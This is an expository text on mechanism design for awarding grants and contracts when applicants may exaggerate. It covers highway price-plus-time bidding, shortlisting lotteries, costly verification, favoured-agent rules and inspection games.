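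An example in *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (Li and Qiu, 2023) shows why the winner-pays rule leads to higher claims. Two proposers compete for a prize worth 1, and each has a project worth either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability. The penalty is half the square of the exaggeration. A weak proposer wins a quarter of the time by being honest and three quarters of the time by imitating a strong one, so strong proposers have to claim enough to make imitation unprofitable. If everyone pays the penalty, a claim of 1 is enough. If only the winner pays, an imitator avoids the penalty a quarter of the time, and strong proposers have to claim about 1.155. Their expected gain falls from 0.625 to 0.589, even though they pay nothing when they lose.

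But checking everyone takes n times as many checks. If the foundation instead keeps the same number of checks and chooses whom to check at random from all the proposers, each faces an expected rate of s/n. With two proposers, the rate is $1,000 a point, which is just enough to keep both honest. With three, the winner exaggerates by 32 points on average, compared with 25 if the foundation checks only winners. With ten, the averages are 227 and 41. So with three or more proposers, the foundation in this example does better to check only winners. It may also have little choice, since it cannot penalize losers by taking back a grant they never received.

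Li and Qiu also consider a principal who wants to spare proposers the losses from exaggerating. They find that she should sometimes choose by lottery, with better odds for higher claims, so that proposers in some range have no reason to exaggerate. A lottery that only partly removes the incentive is never the best choice. With one prize and many proposers, the lottery needs to cover only a narrow group near the top. Their projects are almost equally good, so the principal loses little by choosing among them at random, while they would otherwise lose a lot trying to outdo one another. The argument for a lottery is stronger when exaggeration wastes real effort than when it leads to a fine that the foundation collects.

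### Roads promised by a certain day

Highway departments in the United States have tried something close to a proportional penalty. In an ordinary contract the lowest price wins and the department sets the deadline. In price-plus-time bidding, usually known as A+B bidding, each contractor names a price and a number of days, and the department ranks the bids by

price + (weight × days promised).

The lowest score wins. The weight is an amount of money per day, meant to reflect the cost of the roadworks to drivers. If the weight is $10,000 per day, a bid of $5.2 million and 70 days scores $5.9 million and beats a bid of $5 million and 100 days, which scores $6 million.

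The contract also sets a daily penalty for finishing later than promised and sometimes a daily bonus for finishing earlier. A contractor who promises too few days is exaggerating, and the department can check only the winner's promise because nobody else builds the road.

The size of the penalty relative to the weight matters most. Suppose the weight is $10,000 a day, the penalty is $6,000 a day, and a contractor expects to need 70 days. By promising 69, the contractor can raise the price by $10,000 without changing the score, then pay $6,000 for the late day and keep $4,000. Each further day cut from the promise earns another $4,000, down to zero days. Bajari and Lewis report in a 2011 revision of their paper that California's highway department mistakenly set the penalty below the weight in some of its first price-plus-time contracts, and contractors promised to finish in a single day.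 The department later set the penalty equal to the weight.

Even then, a contractor may gain by promising too little time if there is no bonus. Finishing ahead of a cautious promise earns nothing, while a shorter promise would have allowed a higher price. If the bonus, the penalty and the weight are equal, the gain disappears, because each day cut from the promise adds $10,000 to the price but later raises the penalty or reduces the bonus by the same amount.

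In Bajari and Lewis's model, one number sums up a contractor's position. It is the expected cost of building the road, plus the expected penalties minus bonuses, plus the weight multiplied by the days promised. Contractors compete on this number as they would on cost in a first-price auction. If they all follow the same strategy, the one with the lowest number wins, even if the promised dates are false. Likewise, inflated claims in the grant example still rank the projects correctly.

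### What contractors did in Minnesota

Bajari and Lewis tested the model on contracts that Minnesota awarded between 1997 and 2007. They had daily progress records for 248 standard contracts and the bids for 29 price-plus-time contracts, which attracted 123 bids in all. The price-plus-time projects were large, with an average estimated cost of $11.5 million. The weight and the penalty both averaged about $10,900 a day, and the bonus averaged about $5,100. The department used four combinations of the three rates:

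| Daily rates | Contracts | Predicted promise | What bidders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus; penalty equals weight | 10 | So few days that the work will almost always be late | Promised fewer days than with equal rates, but not impossibly few |
| Small bonus; penalty equals weight | 3 | Same as above | No clear difference from equal rates |
| All three equal | 15 | Any number of days | Promised many days and finished early |
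| Weight above penalty and bonus | 1 | Zero days | Asked to promise zero days, then promised few |

Many bidders on the contract with the high weight had evidently worked out the best strategy for themselves. They phoned the department to ask whether they could promise zero days, and when it said it might reject such a bid as irregular, they promised a low number instead.

With no bonus, the times bidders promised, as a share of the maximum allowed, were about 15 percentage points lower than with three equal rates. The model predicts a larger drop, with winners promising so little time that they nearly always finish late. When there was little or no bonus, winners tended to finish within 10% of the promised time and were often early. Bajari and Lewis suggest that some contractors didn't understand the incentives, but think it more likely that they feared rejection for an unrealistic promise.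 If so, the department's power to reject a bid helped limit exaggeration, a role the penalty plays in the model.

Profit alone also doesn't explain how bidders behaved when the three rates were equal. They could have promised to finish very quickly, charged a higher price and paid the penalties for the same expected profit, but none did. Instead, they allowed themselves more time than they needed and collected the bonuses. Perhaps contractors prefer a bonus to a penalty even when the money is the same, or perhaps finishing late harms their reputation.

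The standard contracts provide more evidence that contractors pay attention to penalties. The daily penalty rises at set thresholds of contract size. In the later years of the data, for example, it rose from $150 to $300 at a contract size of $25,000. Bids just below such thresholds were far more common than bids just above them. More than a fifth of the contracts also finished exactly on time or a day early, just before penalties would have begun.

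The official penalty was much larger than the expected one, though. The department charged the penalty on only 29% of standard contracts that finished late, because the engineer in charge could waive it. If a department enforced price-plus-time contracts as loosely, a $10,000 daily penalty would cost a late contractor only $2,900 a day on average. With a weight of $10,000, contractors would profit from promising impossible dates even though the weight equaled the official penalty. The department therefore has to compare the weight with the expected penalty, as the foundation does with s.

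The sample has only 29 contracts, and only one had the weight above the penalty. The department also chose the rates for each project, so differences between projects may explain some of the variation in promised time. And a contractor who promises to finish quickly may be telling the truth, since hiring more workers can speed up the job. Bajari and Lewis studied more than 1,300 contracts in California, including 79 price-plus-time contracts in five districts. Winning bidders on the price-plus-time contracts promised to finish in about 60% of the time the engineers had estimated, and most finished in about the time they had promised. The daily penalty in these contracts was about $12,000, compared with $7,000 in standard ones, and seems to have been high enough to keep contractors to a much faster schedule.

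### The case for three equal rates

Gupta, Snir and Chen (2015), in *Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding*, recommend setting the bonus, penalty and weight equal and leaving the bonus uncapped. Their model includes uncertainty about how long the work will take and a reputation cost for finishing late. Late contractors may have to pay more for the bonds that guarantee their work and may win fewer contracts in future. This cost adds to the official penalty, which may help explain why contractors in Minnesota didn't promise impossible dates when the penalty only equalled the weight. Gupta and colleagues also find that a department may be justified in setting the weight below the true cost of the traffic disruption.

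Bajari and Lewis also favour equal bonuses and penalties, because when the bonus for each day early equals the penalty for each day late, the number of days contractors promised no longer affects how fast they work. The department then doesn't have to rely on their making the right promise.

Kosmopoulou and Zhou (2014), in *Understanding A+B Bidding Patterns and Policy Implications for ODOT Project Lettings*, surveyed state highway departments for the Oklahoma Department of Transportation and found that 23 of the 44 that replied used price-plus-time bidding. Many capped the total bonus, often at the 5% of project cost that the federal highway agency recommends, but they usually did not cap penalties. Once a contractor reaches the cap, saving another day earns no further bonus, so the three rates are no longer equal in practice.

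With equal rates, an inaccurate promise of days does no harm, because every change in the promise has an equal and opposite effect on the price. Grant applicants have no price to adjust, so the foundation could not copy the rule by adding a bonus for modest claims. With two proposers and an expected rate of $4,000 a point for both the penalty and the bonus, anyone with a project worth more than 50 points would understate its value. The winning claim would be 8 points too low on average, and the foundation would pay out about $33,000 more in bonuses than it collected in penalties.

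## Deciding how many competitors to admit

If applicants are honest, having more of them helps the foundation, because the best of ten projects is usually better than the best of two. But when the flat penalty for lying is smaller than the prize, picking the highest claim amounts to picking at random, and extra applicants don't help.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk worked out the best selection rule for this situation. It recovers some of the benefit of competition, but only up to a limit, and a handful of proposers is often enough to reach that limit.

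### Why weak proposers must keep a chance

Proposers will be honest only if the weakest has at least 1 − c times the strongest's chance of winning, or one tenth of that chance if c is 0.9. If ten honest applicants competed and the highest claim won, someone with a project worth 95 would win 63% of the time. Someone with a worthless project would then need at least a 6.3% chance of winning to stay honest, but would have none.

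The foundation can close this gap by giving weak projects some chance of winning and by limiting the chance of the strongest, which makes imitating them less attractive. If the strongest applicant wins only 30% of the time, giving the weakest a 3% chance is enough.

Harmful projects benefit in the same way, because their proposers can lie too. If values ran from −80 to 20, four projects in five would be worse than nothing. Under Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's condition, the foundation should then give the grant to nobody unless c is above about 0.94.

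### A floor and a cap for a few proposers

With few proposers, the best rule accepts only claims between a floor and a cap and gives the prize to the highest claim, breaking ties at random. Proposers whose projects are worth less than the floor claim the floor, which doesn't count as a lie, and those whose projects are worth more than the cap claim the cap.

Suppose Ada and Bo don't know each other's values and c is 0.9, which makes the best floor 19 and the best cap 94. If Ada's project is worth 10, she claims 19 and wins only if Bo's project is also below the floor and she wins the coin toss, which happens 9.7% of the time. If she claims 94, she wins 97% of the time but keeps only a tenth of the prize on average, so either claim gets her 9.7% of the prize on average. People with better projects gain even less by lying, because honesty already gives them a higher chance of winning. The foundation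 gets 66.5 points on average, almost as much as the 66.7 it would get if everyone were honest and the best project always won.

A higher floor gives weak proposers a better chance, which allows a higher cap, but it also makes the foundation treat more of the weaker projects alike. In the grant example, the best compromise satisfies

100 − cap = floor × √(1 − c).

When more people apply, a weak project is less likely to win, so the floor has to rise and the cap fall. With three applicants, the floor is 50 and the cap is 84. With five, they are 75 and 76.

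### One bar and a draw for many

With six or more applicants, the floor and the cap meet. The foundation then only needs to ask whether a project is worth at least 76. It shortlists everyone who says yes and a small random share of those who say no, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, it draws from all the applicants. With ten applicants, it should shortlist about 9% of those whose projects are worth less than 76. Each of them then wins 3.2% of the time, and each applicant with a project worth at least 76 wins 32% of the time. This is the 10-to-1 ratio needed to keep applicants honest.

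Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare this to a lottery in which people hold different numbers of tickets. Give each applicant above the bar one ticket and each one below it 1 − c of a ticket. If the bar is a fraction b of the way up the scale, the winner's average value in a large pool is

100 × (1 − cb²) / [2(1 − cb)].

This is highest when b = 1/(1 + √(1 − c)). At that point the average value of the winner equals the bar itself. If a project just below the bar were worth more than the average winner, the foundation could raise the average by giving that applicant a full ticket. If a project just above the bar were worth less than the average winner, it could gain by taking part of a ticket away. The ceiling in the grant example is therefore

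100 / (1 + √(1 − c)).

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that no rule for choosing and penalizing the winner can beat this, whatever the number of proposers.

The ceiling has the same form as the value of the best honest project, which can be written as 100/(1 + 1/n). So a foundation facing any number of strategic applicants can do no better than it would with 1/√(1 − c) honest ones:

| Expected loss share, c | Ceiling | Equivalent number of honest proposers | Proposers needed to reach the ceiling |
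|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 10 | 26 |

### Where extra proposers stop helping

The foundation needs enough applicants to reach the ceiling. In the grant example, the ticket rule gives the prize to someone above the bar with probability b, so the chance that at least one of n applicants is above the bar, 1 − b^n, must be at least b. With c = 0.5, b is 0.59, and two applicants are enough because they give a chance of 0.66. With c = 0.9, b is 0.76, and six applicants are needed because five give a chance of 0.75 and six give 0.81.

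Most of the benefit arrives before that number. These are the foundation's averages with c = 0.9:

| Proposers | Everyone honest, best project wins | Best rule for strategic proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 66.5 |
| 3 | 75 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 75.4 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 76.0 |

The fourth applicant adds about two points, the fifth about half a point, the sixth about a hundredth of a point, and any beyond that add nothing. These numbers assume that values are evenly spread. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also show that, for any spread, adding applicants is useless once there are 1/(1 − c) of them, which is two when c is 0.5 and ten when c is 0.9.

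A foundation with weak enforcement should therefore pay for better checks before it pays to attract applicants. If c is 0.5, a thousand applicants give it only 59, but if it raises c to 0.75, two applicants give it 65. This advice applies to flat penalties, because under a proportional penalty the best of many projects can still win.

### When each check costs money

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume that checking is free. Li's *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (2017) adds a cost for each check and lets the principal decide how often to check. A liar who is caught loses a fixed share of the prize, so the principal can deter lying either by checking more often or by giving weak proposers a better chance of winning.

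In Li's model, the best rule has up to two thresholds. If every claim is below the lower one, the principal picks a proposer at random and checks nobody. If the highest claim falls between the two, it wins and she sometimes checks it. If any claims are above the upper threshold, she picks one of those at random and always checks it.

Suppose a check costs the foundation the equivalent of 9 points of project value and a liar it catches loses 90% of the prize. Applying Li's formulas to the grant example gives these thresholds:

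| Proposers | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Average value minus checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | None | 59.6 |
| 3 | 52 | 91 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 68 | 84 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 76 | 80 | 69.2 |
| 6 or more | 79 | 79 | 69.3 |

With two applicants, the foundation needs no upper threshold. It gives the grant to the higher claim if that claim is above 45, and checks a winning claim of 60 about 70% of the time and a claim of 100 about 86% of the time. With three applicants, someone with a worthless project is much less likely to win honestly. Checking every high claim would no longer be enough to deter that person, so the foundation also has to make high claims less likely to win. With six or more applicants, the two thresholds meet and the rule becomes a shortlist.

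When checks are more expensive, this change happens only with more applicants. If a check cost 18 points, a single threshold would still be best with three applicants. The foundation would save money by leaving more of the weaker projects to chance, which would also give their proposers less reason to lie.

The effect of a harsher penalty is harder to predict. It deters liars directly, which lets the foundation distinguish better among strong projects. But it also makes each check more effective, so the foundation relies less on giving weak projects a chance, and their proposers become more tempted to exaggerate. In Li's example with eight proposers, the top group that the principal treats alike first grows and then shrinks as the penalty rises.

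### What caps, grades and lotteries give up

Capping the scale has very little downside when there are only two or three proposers, but a cap doesn't work without a floor. If the foundation accepted claims up to 94 and had no floor, someone with a worthless project would still have no chance of winning honestly and would claim 94.

Coarse grades lose more information but allow more room for error. With two applicants, the foundation could ask only whether each project is worth more than 50, prefer a yes to a no, and toss a coin if the answers match. It would get 62.5 points on average instead of 66.5, but applicants would stay honest as long as c was at least two thirds. The floor of 19 and the cap of 94 stop working once c drops below 0.9. A foundation that has to guess what the prize is worth and how well its audits work may find this safety margin worth losing four points.

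With ten applicants and c = 0.9, the shortlisting rule loses more from grants to projects below the bar than from the draw among the finalists. Projects below the bar receive 24% of grants and are worth 38 on average. A winner from above the bar is worth 88 on average, only three points less than the best of ten honest applicants. Yet a foundation that relies on applicants' own claims can't just exclude projects below the bar. If it drew only from applicants who claimed to be above the bar, everyone would claim to be above it.

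Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest that organisations already do similar things under other names. A funding agency may sort applications into broad categories, set aside money for each and choose at random within them. A college may enter everyone who misses a merit scholarship in a draw for need-based scholarships. They also mention stories on job forums about personnel departments that throw away every fifth application. In the model, this does not hurt the employer if there are more than enough applicants.

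A foundation that can check fewer proposals than it has grants to award faces the same problem. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a principal who has m prizes and can check only k proposers before the award, where k is smaller than m. Under the best rule, a proposer wins on merit if their claim is among the m highest and above a high cutoff, or among the k highest and above a lower cutoff. The principal checks k of these winners at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and gives nothing to anyone caught lying. She allocates any remaining prizes by lottery, which gives weak proposers a reason to be honest.

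That rule works only if proposers don't know one another's claims. A weak proposer who learned that more than m rivals were above the high cutoff would know that no prizes would be left for the lottery, and would do better to lie. The foundation should therefore keep claims sealed until everyone has applied.

### Proposers who are not alike

The ceiling assumes that every proposer's value comes from the same distribution, so an extra applicant is no better than the others on average. Attracting better applicants would raise the ceiling. If all values lay between 50 and 100 instead of between 0 and 100, the ceiling with c = 0.9 would rise from 76 to 88. A foundation that has reached its ceiling can still gain by advertising where strong applicants are likely to see it.

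If the principal can see which group each proposer belongs to, she may want to treat the groups differently. Li considers two groups, one of which tends to have more valuable projects. With few proposers, the principal favours this stronger group when no claim is above the threshold. With many, and if the difference between the groups is large enough, she ignores the weaker group. Adding a competitor can therefore help some of the existing ones. In one of Li's examples, two proposers from the stronger group compete with two from the weaker one. When a third joins the stronger group, the principal stops considering the weaker group, and the stronger group's original two proposers are at least as likely to win as before, whatever their projects are worth.

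The principal's attitude to risk can also change with the number of proposers. Li considers two groups with the same average value, one more varied than the other. Li finds that the principal favours the less varied group if there are few proposers, because she gains less from checking people whose values she can already guess fairly well. If there are many, she favours the more varied group, because she chooses at random among those above the bar and that group contains more exceptional projects.

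Such rules could be unfair to a strong applicant from a group that is weaker on average, and in hiring they could be illegal. They also require the principal to know how values are distributed within each group. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* does not assume she knows this, but its method requires repeated competitions.

### Keeping to the draw

These rules also sometimes require the principal to give the prize to a project she knows is weak. With ten applicants and c = 0.9, a project below the bar wins the draw about 18% of the time even though at least one other project is above it. The foundation will be tempted to overrule that result, since the honest applicants have told it which projects are better. But if applicants expect it to overrule the draw, those with weak projects no longer have a reason to be honest.

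Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk describe another version of the rule that partly avoids this temptation. The foundation discards some applications at random, then draws from those left that are above the bar, or from all those left if none is. In the example, it would keep five applications about 80% of the time and six otherwise. It would still get 76 on average and would never pass over a strong project it had read about. But it would have to discard the other applications unread and resist going back to them when all the remaining projects turned out to be weak.

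Asking only whether a project is above the bar helps as well. If the foundation collected exact values, it would want to pick the highest finalist, and everyone would again have a reason to exaggerate.

### The cost of applying

Extra applicants do no harm in the model because it assumes that applying takes no time or money and that the mix of projects stays the same. But *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) cites a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on each application. At that rate, going from five applicants to fifty would add more than 5,000 hours of work and improve the winning project by about a hundredth of a point when c is 0.9.

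Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model this waste and find that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort of writing them all may be worth as much as the funded research. A partial lottery, in which the funder draws winners from all the proposals that meet a standard, reduces the effort but supports less valuable projects on average. In their model, the net gain per grant depends on the share of proposals that enter the draw, not on the share that wins. A lottery that admits 45% and funds 15% therefore does as well per grant as an ordinary competition that funds 45%. Their numerical examples use illustrative values rather than data. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, points out that the effort need not be excessive if the effort itself serves the public good.

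A lottery may also attract weaker applicants. In a model by Carnehl and colleagues, people apply only if their chance of winning justifies the cost. When selection is noisier, merit matters less, so more people with weak projects apply. In the shortlisting example with ten applicants, a worthless project has a 3.2% chance of winning $100,000, so its proposer should apply if applying costs less than about $3,200. With a hundred applicants, that threshold drops to about $320, which discourages some weak applicants.

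It could still do damage before it stops. Suppose the draw attracts extra applicants whose projects are worth no more than 50, they make up half of the pool, and the foundation can't tell them from the rest. With c = 0.9, the ceiling falls from 76 to 65. Requiring a moderate amount of time or money to apply could keep these people out, though it might also deter good applicants who are short of either.

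Applications rose sharply when one large funder introduced a draw. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), its small research grants attracted about 600 applications a round before the trial began in 2022 and more than 1,100 in the latest round it reported. The academy's Fellows decide which applications are good enough to enter the draw, and about 60% have qualified in each round. In the 2025–26 round, the academy received more than 1,200 applications for 244 grants.

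The academy welcomed the wider range of applicants, and other changes may explain part of the increase in applications. Because its Fellows judge quality themselves, the academy can keep weak applications out of the draw, which a foundation that relies on applicants' claims can't do. The share of applications that passed their review stayed around 60% as numbers grew, so there is no clear sign that the draw mainly attracted weak ones.

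A funder can discourage applications by penalizing rejected applicants. For some of its grants, the European Research Council bars people from reapplying for two years if their application fails at an early stage. Carnehl and colleagues explain that such a rule leads people with weak projects to wait until they have better ones, but also makes applying more attractive to everyone else because they face fewer rivals. The effect on the winners is uncertain because a funder with fewer applicants has to lower its standards to spend the same budget.

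## Checking before the award, and keeping the promise to check

Extra competitors can add only so much because a liar can expect to keep part of the prize. If the foundation checks before it pays the grant, the best project can win no matter how many people apply, but every check costs money. Ben-Porath and colleagues worked out which checks are worth paying for when the principal cannot fine anyone.

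### A default proposer and a threshold

In a favoured-agent mechanism, the principal names one proposer in advance. That proposer gets the prize without a check unless a rival claims more than a set threshold. If a rival does, the principal checks the highest claim, whoever made it, and awards the prize to that proposer only if the check confirms the claim. Ben-Porath and colleagues, who gave the mechanism this name, prove that no other rule gives the principal more on average after subtracting the cost of checking.

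Suppose Ada is the default and the threshold is 40. If Bo claims 30, Ada gets the grant without a check, even if her project is worth only 10. If Bo claims 60 and Ada claims 75, the foundation checks Ada. If Bo claims 60 and Ada claims 20, it checks Bo.

Neither Ada nor Bo can gain by exaggerating. If Bo's project is worth 30, he can clear the threshold only by lying, and if his claim is then the highest, the foundation will check it and turn him down. If his project is worth 60, a bigger claim changes the result only when Ada has claimed more than 60, and then the foundation will check his false claim. Ada wins whatever she says if Bo claims less than 40. If he claims more, exaggerating can change the result for her only by making her claim the highest, and then the foundation will check it.

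This reasoning doesn't depend on what either of them expects the other to claim, so the foundation no longer has to keep claims sealed, as it did when it had more grants than checks. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show that for any rule that makes honesty the best choice on average, another rule makes it the best choice whatever the rivals report, with the same chances of winning and the same expected checking costs. The result can fail when checks can give wrong results.

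Checking the highest claim alone is enough because a losing claim earns nothing, whether true or false. But without a fine, the check has to catch every lie. If it missed one lie in twenty, Bo would gain by claiming 100 with a project worth 30. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a rule close to theirs is still nearly optimal when checks are nearly perfect, but they leave open which rule is best when errors are more common.

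### Solving for the threshold

The threshold balances the cost of a check against the chance of finding a better project. Let k be the cost of a check, in points of project value, and t the value of the default proposer's project. The threshold t* satisfies

E(t) = E(max{t, t*}) − k,

where E stands for the average. The left side is what the principal expects if she gives the default proposer the prize unchecked. The right side is what she expects if a rival has a project worth exactly t* and she pays to give the prize to the better of the two.

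In the grant example, the left side is 50. On the right, Ada's project is worth less than t* with probability t*/100, and in those cases choosing the rival gains t*/2 on average. The right side is therefore 50 + t*²/200 − k, which gives

t* = √(200k).

The threshold is 20 if a check costs 2 points and 40 if it costs 8. If a check costs 50 or more, no claim is worth checking and Ada always gets the grant.

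| Cost of a check | Threshold | Chance that no check is needed | Average value minus checking costs | The same if the foundation always checks the higher claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20% | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| 8 | 40 | 40% | 60.8 | 58.7 |

These figures are for two proposers. The threshold stays the same when more people apply, but the chance that every rival falls below it shrinks quickly. With a cost of 8 and ten proposers, the foundation avoids a check only about once in 4,000 competitions. Naming a default is therefore most useful when there are few competitors.

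The threshold can be 40, even though Ada's project is worth 50 on average, because a claim above the threshold only makes the foundation compare the two projects. If Bo claims 45 and Ada's project is worth 80, she still wins the grant.

When comparing claims, the principal also subtracts the cost of checking each proposer. After this subtraction, a rival's claim must exceed t* minus the cost of checking the default. If the costs are equal, they cancel out, and a rival has to claim more than t*, which is 40 here. Suppose instead that checking Ada costs 8 and checking Bo costs 2. Ada should be the default, because her threshold minus her cost is 32, while Bo's is only 18. Bo then has to claim more than 34, which is 32 plus the cost of checking him. If he claims 60 and Ada claims 65, he wins by 58 to 57 after the costs are subtracted, even though her project is better.

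This gives proposers a reason to be hard to check. If checking either proposer cost 2 and the foundation chose the default at random, each would win half the time. If Ada kept such messy records that checking her cost 8, she would become the default and win 52% of the time, and the foundation's average would fall from 64.9 to 63.5. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a principal may do better with a different rule if proposers can influence these costs.

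The possibility of a fine makes the rule cheaper to run. If the fine equals the prize, the earlier formula V/(V + L) gives one half, so the foundation needs to check only half of the claims it would otherwise have to check. The expected cost of checking each of these claims falls from 8 to 4, which lowers the threshold from 40 to 28 and raises the average with two proposers from 60.8 to 63.4.

### What the default does to incentives

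The outcome changes abruptly when Bo's claim crosses the threshold. If he claims 39, Ada wins unchecked, but if he claims 41, the foundation checks whichever claim is higher. Bo has no reason to exaggerate a 39 to 41, because he could win only by passing a check that he would fail. But the foundation may be worse off when his project improves. If Ada's project is worth 70 and the value of Bo's rises from 39 to 41, Ada still wins, but the foundation loses 8 points by checking her claim.

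Being the default improves a proposer's chance of winning. When checking costs 8, Ada, the default, wins 58% of the time and Bo 42%, although their projects are equally good on average. In 8% of competitions, she wins by default even though Bo's project is better. When the proposers are alike, the foundation can choose the default at random without losing anything. When they differ, Ben-Porath and colleagues find that it should favour someone who is expensive to check, has better projects on average or has a more predictable value. They also warn that a permanent favourite can look like bias. For instance, if a government made one town the default site for a hospital, the other towns might put political pressure on it, so treating everyone alike may be worth some loss.

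The default can also be something other than a proposer, such as renewing last year's grant. A new claim then has to exceed the value of the renewal by more than the cost of the check. If the renewal is worth 62 and a check costs 8, the foundation should renew unless a proposer claims more than 70. The foundation has to check every new winner, because no proposer can win by default.

If a check costs 8, renewal is the better default when it is worth more than 32. This is true even though a proposer funded without a check is worth 50 on average, because the foundation can still check and fund high claims when renewal is the default. With two proposers and a renewal worth 40, the foundation averages 62.4 if renewal is the default and 60.8 if Ada is.

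### The least checking that keeps reports truthful

A default saves checks because it gives someone a reward that doesn't depend on a claim. Meir and colleagues prove a general result about this trade-off for students who grade their own exams. They require that honesty be a student's best choice whatever the others do, that an honest student never get less than he or she deserves, and that no grade fall below −ξ.

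No scheme that meets these conditions can beat the rule described earlier, which guarantees everyone a grade of γ and checks a higher claim t with probability (t − γ)/(t + ξ). For any such scheme, there is a γ at which the rule checks no more students on average than the scheme does and gives no more in excess grades, either on average or to any one student. This holds for any distribution of students' abilities, provided that checks are exact.

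The proof considers any scheme that meets the conditions, with γ as the most that a liar can expect from it. Honest students must also expect at least γ, or they would lie, so anyone who deserves less than γ gets more than they deserve. An unchecked claim of t must earn at least t, because it might be true. If a claim of t is checked with probability q, a liar who makes it can therefore expect at least (1 − q)t − qξ. This is no more than γ only if q is at least (t − γ)/(t + ξ), which is exactly how often the rule checks.

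If the grades that students deserve are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the formula gives these figures:

| Grade anyone can have unchecked | Average excess grade | Students checked, lowest grade 0 | Students checked, lowest grade −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 20 | 2 | 48% | 19% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 15% | 7% |

A small guaranteed grade roughly halves the checking needed when the teacher can't give negative grades. The reduction is larger when few students deserve very low grades. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that checking 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade, without any negative grades. They also apply the rule to American incomes in 2013, treating the share of income that people keep after tax as their grade. Everyone in the data should have kept at least 60%, so guaranteeing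 60% doesn't give anyone more than they deserve, and auditing 30% of taxpayers is enough to keep everyone honest.

Although the students don't compete, the formula also fits a single grant if the chance of winning replaces the grade. When a check costs 8, Ada wins at least 40% of the time whatever she claims, and 70% of the time with a project worth 70. By the formula, the foundation must check (70 − 40)/70, or 43%, of her wins, and the favoured-agent rule checks exactly that share. Bo has no guaranteed chance of winning, so the foundation must check him every time he has the winning claim.

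### Why the promise is hard to keep

All these rules assume that the foundation will keep its promise to check. Suppose Ada claims 75 and Bo claims 60, and both are honest because they expect a check. The foundation must then spend 8 points to confirm what it already believes. It would rather save the money and give Ada the grant. But if applicants expect it to skip the check, they no longer have a reason to be honest.

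In a simpler example, Bo is the only applicant, and his project is equally likely to be strong, worth 90, or weak, worth 30. If he admits that it is weak, the foundation renews last year's grant, which is worth 50. If he says that it is strong, the foundation can fund him at once or spend 8 points to check his claim first. If the check exposes a lie, the foundation renews the old grant and Bo pays a fine equal to the prize. The fine goes to someone else, so the foundation doesn't profit from it.

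Complete honesty is not an equilibrium, because the foundation would stop checking and a weak Bo would start to lie. Constant lying is not an equilibrium either. Half of all strong claims would then be false, and a check would save 20 points each time it caught one. The average saving of 10 points would exceed the 8 points spent on each check, so the foundation would always check and Bo would stop lying. Economists call this an inspection game, and in equilibrium both sides act unpredictably.

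Bo will sometimes lie and sometimes be honest only if both leave Bo equally well off on average. With a fine equal to the prize, this happens when the foundation checks half of all strong claims. The foundation will check only some claims if a check saves as many points, on average, as it uses. Since a check uses 8 points and a lie loses the foundation 20, 40% of strong claims must be false, so a weak Bo lies two thirds of the time.

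A change in the fine affects only the first of these calculations, and a change in the cost of a check affects only the second:

| Fine | Cost of a check | Strong claims checked | Weak proposers who lie | Strong claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the prize | 8 | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Three times the prize | 8 | 25% | 67% | 40% |
| Nine times the prize | 8 | 10% | 67% | 40% |
| Equal to the prize | 4 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
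| Equal to the prize | 2 | 50% | 11% | 10% |

A heavier fine discourages lying at first, but checks then catch too few false claims to justify their cost, so the foundation checks less often until lying is as common as before. A cheaper check reduces lying, because the foundation will pay for it even when few claims are false. It also reduces the number of checks. When the cost falls from 8 to 4, the foundation still checks half of all strong claims, but it receives fewer of them, so it checks 31% of applicants instead of 42%.

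With a fine equal to the prize, the foundation averages 63.3 points in this equilibrium. If it could commit to checking just over half of all strong claims, Bo would be honest and the foundation would average about 68. A fine of nine times the prize would raise that to 69.6, because the foundation would need fewer checks. Without that commitment, the average stays at 63.3 whatever the fine.

### What the literature adds

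Tsebelis made the best-known version of this argument in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat rain as a matter of chance, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to drivers. He called confusing the two situations the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and concluded that a larger penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that this holds only in some cases. The question is still open, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) takes it up again with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy what works.

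It fails, for example, when the checker keeps the fine. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models a tax authority that collects the fines and wants as much revenue as possible after paying for its audits. The model rules out "empty threats", audits that the authority would announce but not want to carry out once the tax returns were in. Some taxpayers in the model always report honestly, while the rest lie if it pays.

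Suppose half of all taxpayers have high incomes and half would lie if it paid. A high earner can save $10,000 by reporting a low income, and an audit costs $2,000. With a fine of $10,000, the authority audits 50% of low reports, and 22% of the high earners who are willing to lie do so. With a fine of $30,000, it audits 25% of low reports, and 11% of those high earners lie. The authority gains more from each lie it catches when the fine is larger, so it is willing to audit even when lies are rarer. The foundation could get a similar effect by keeping the fines it imposes, although it would then also profit from false accusations.

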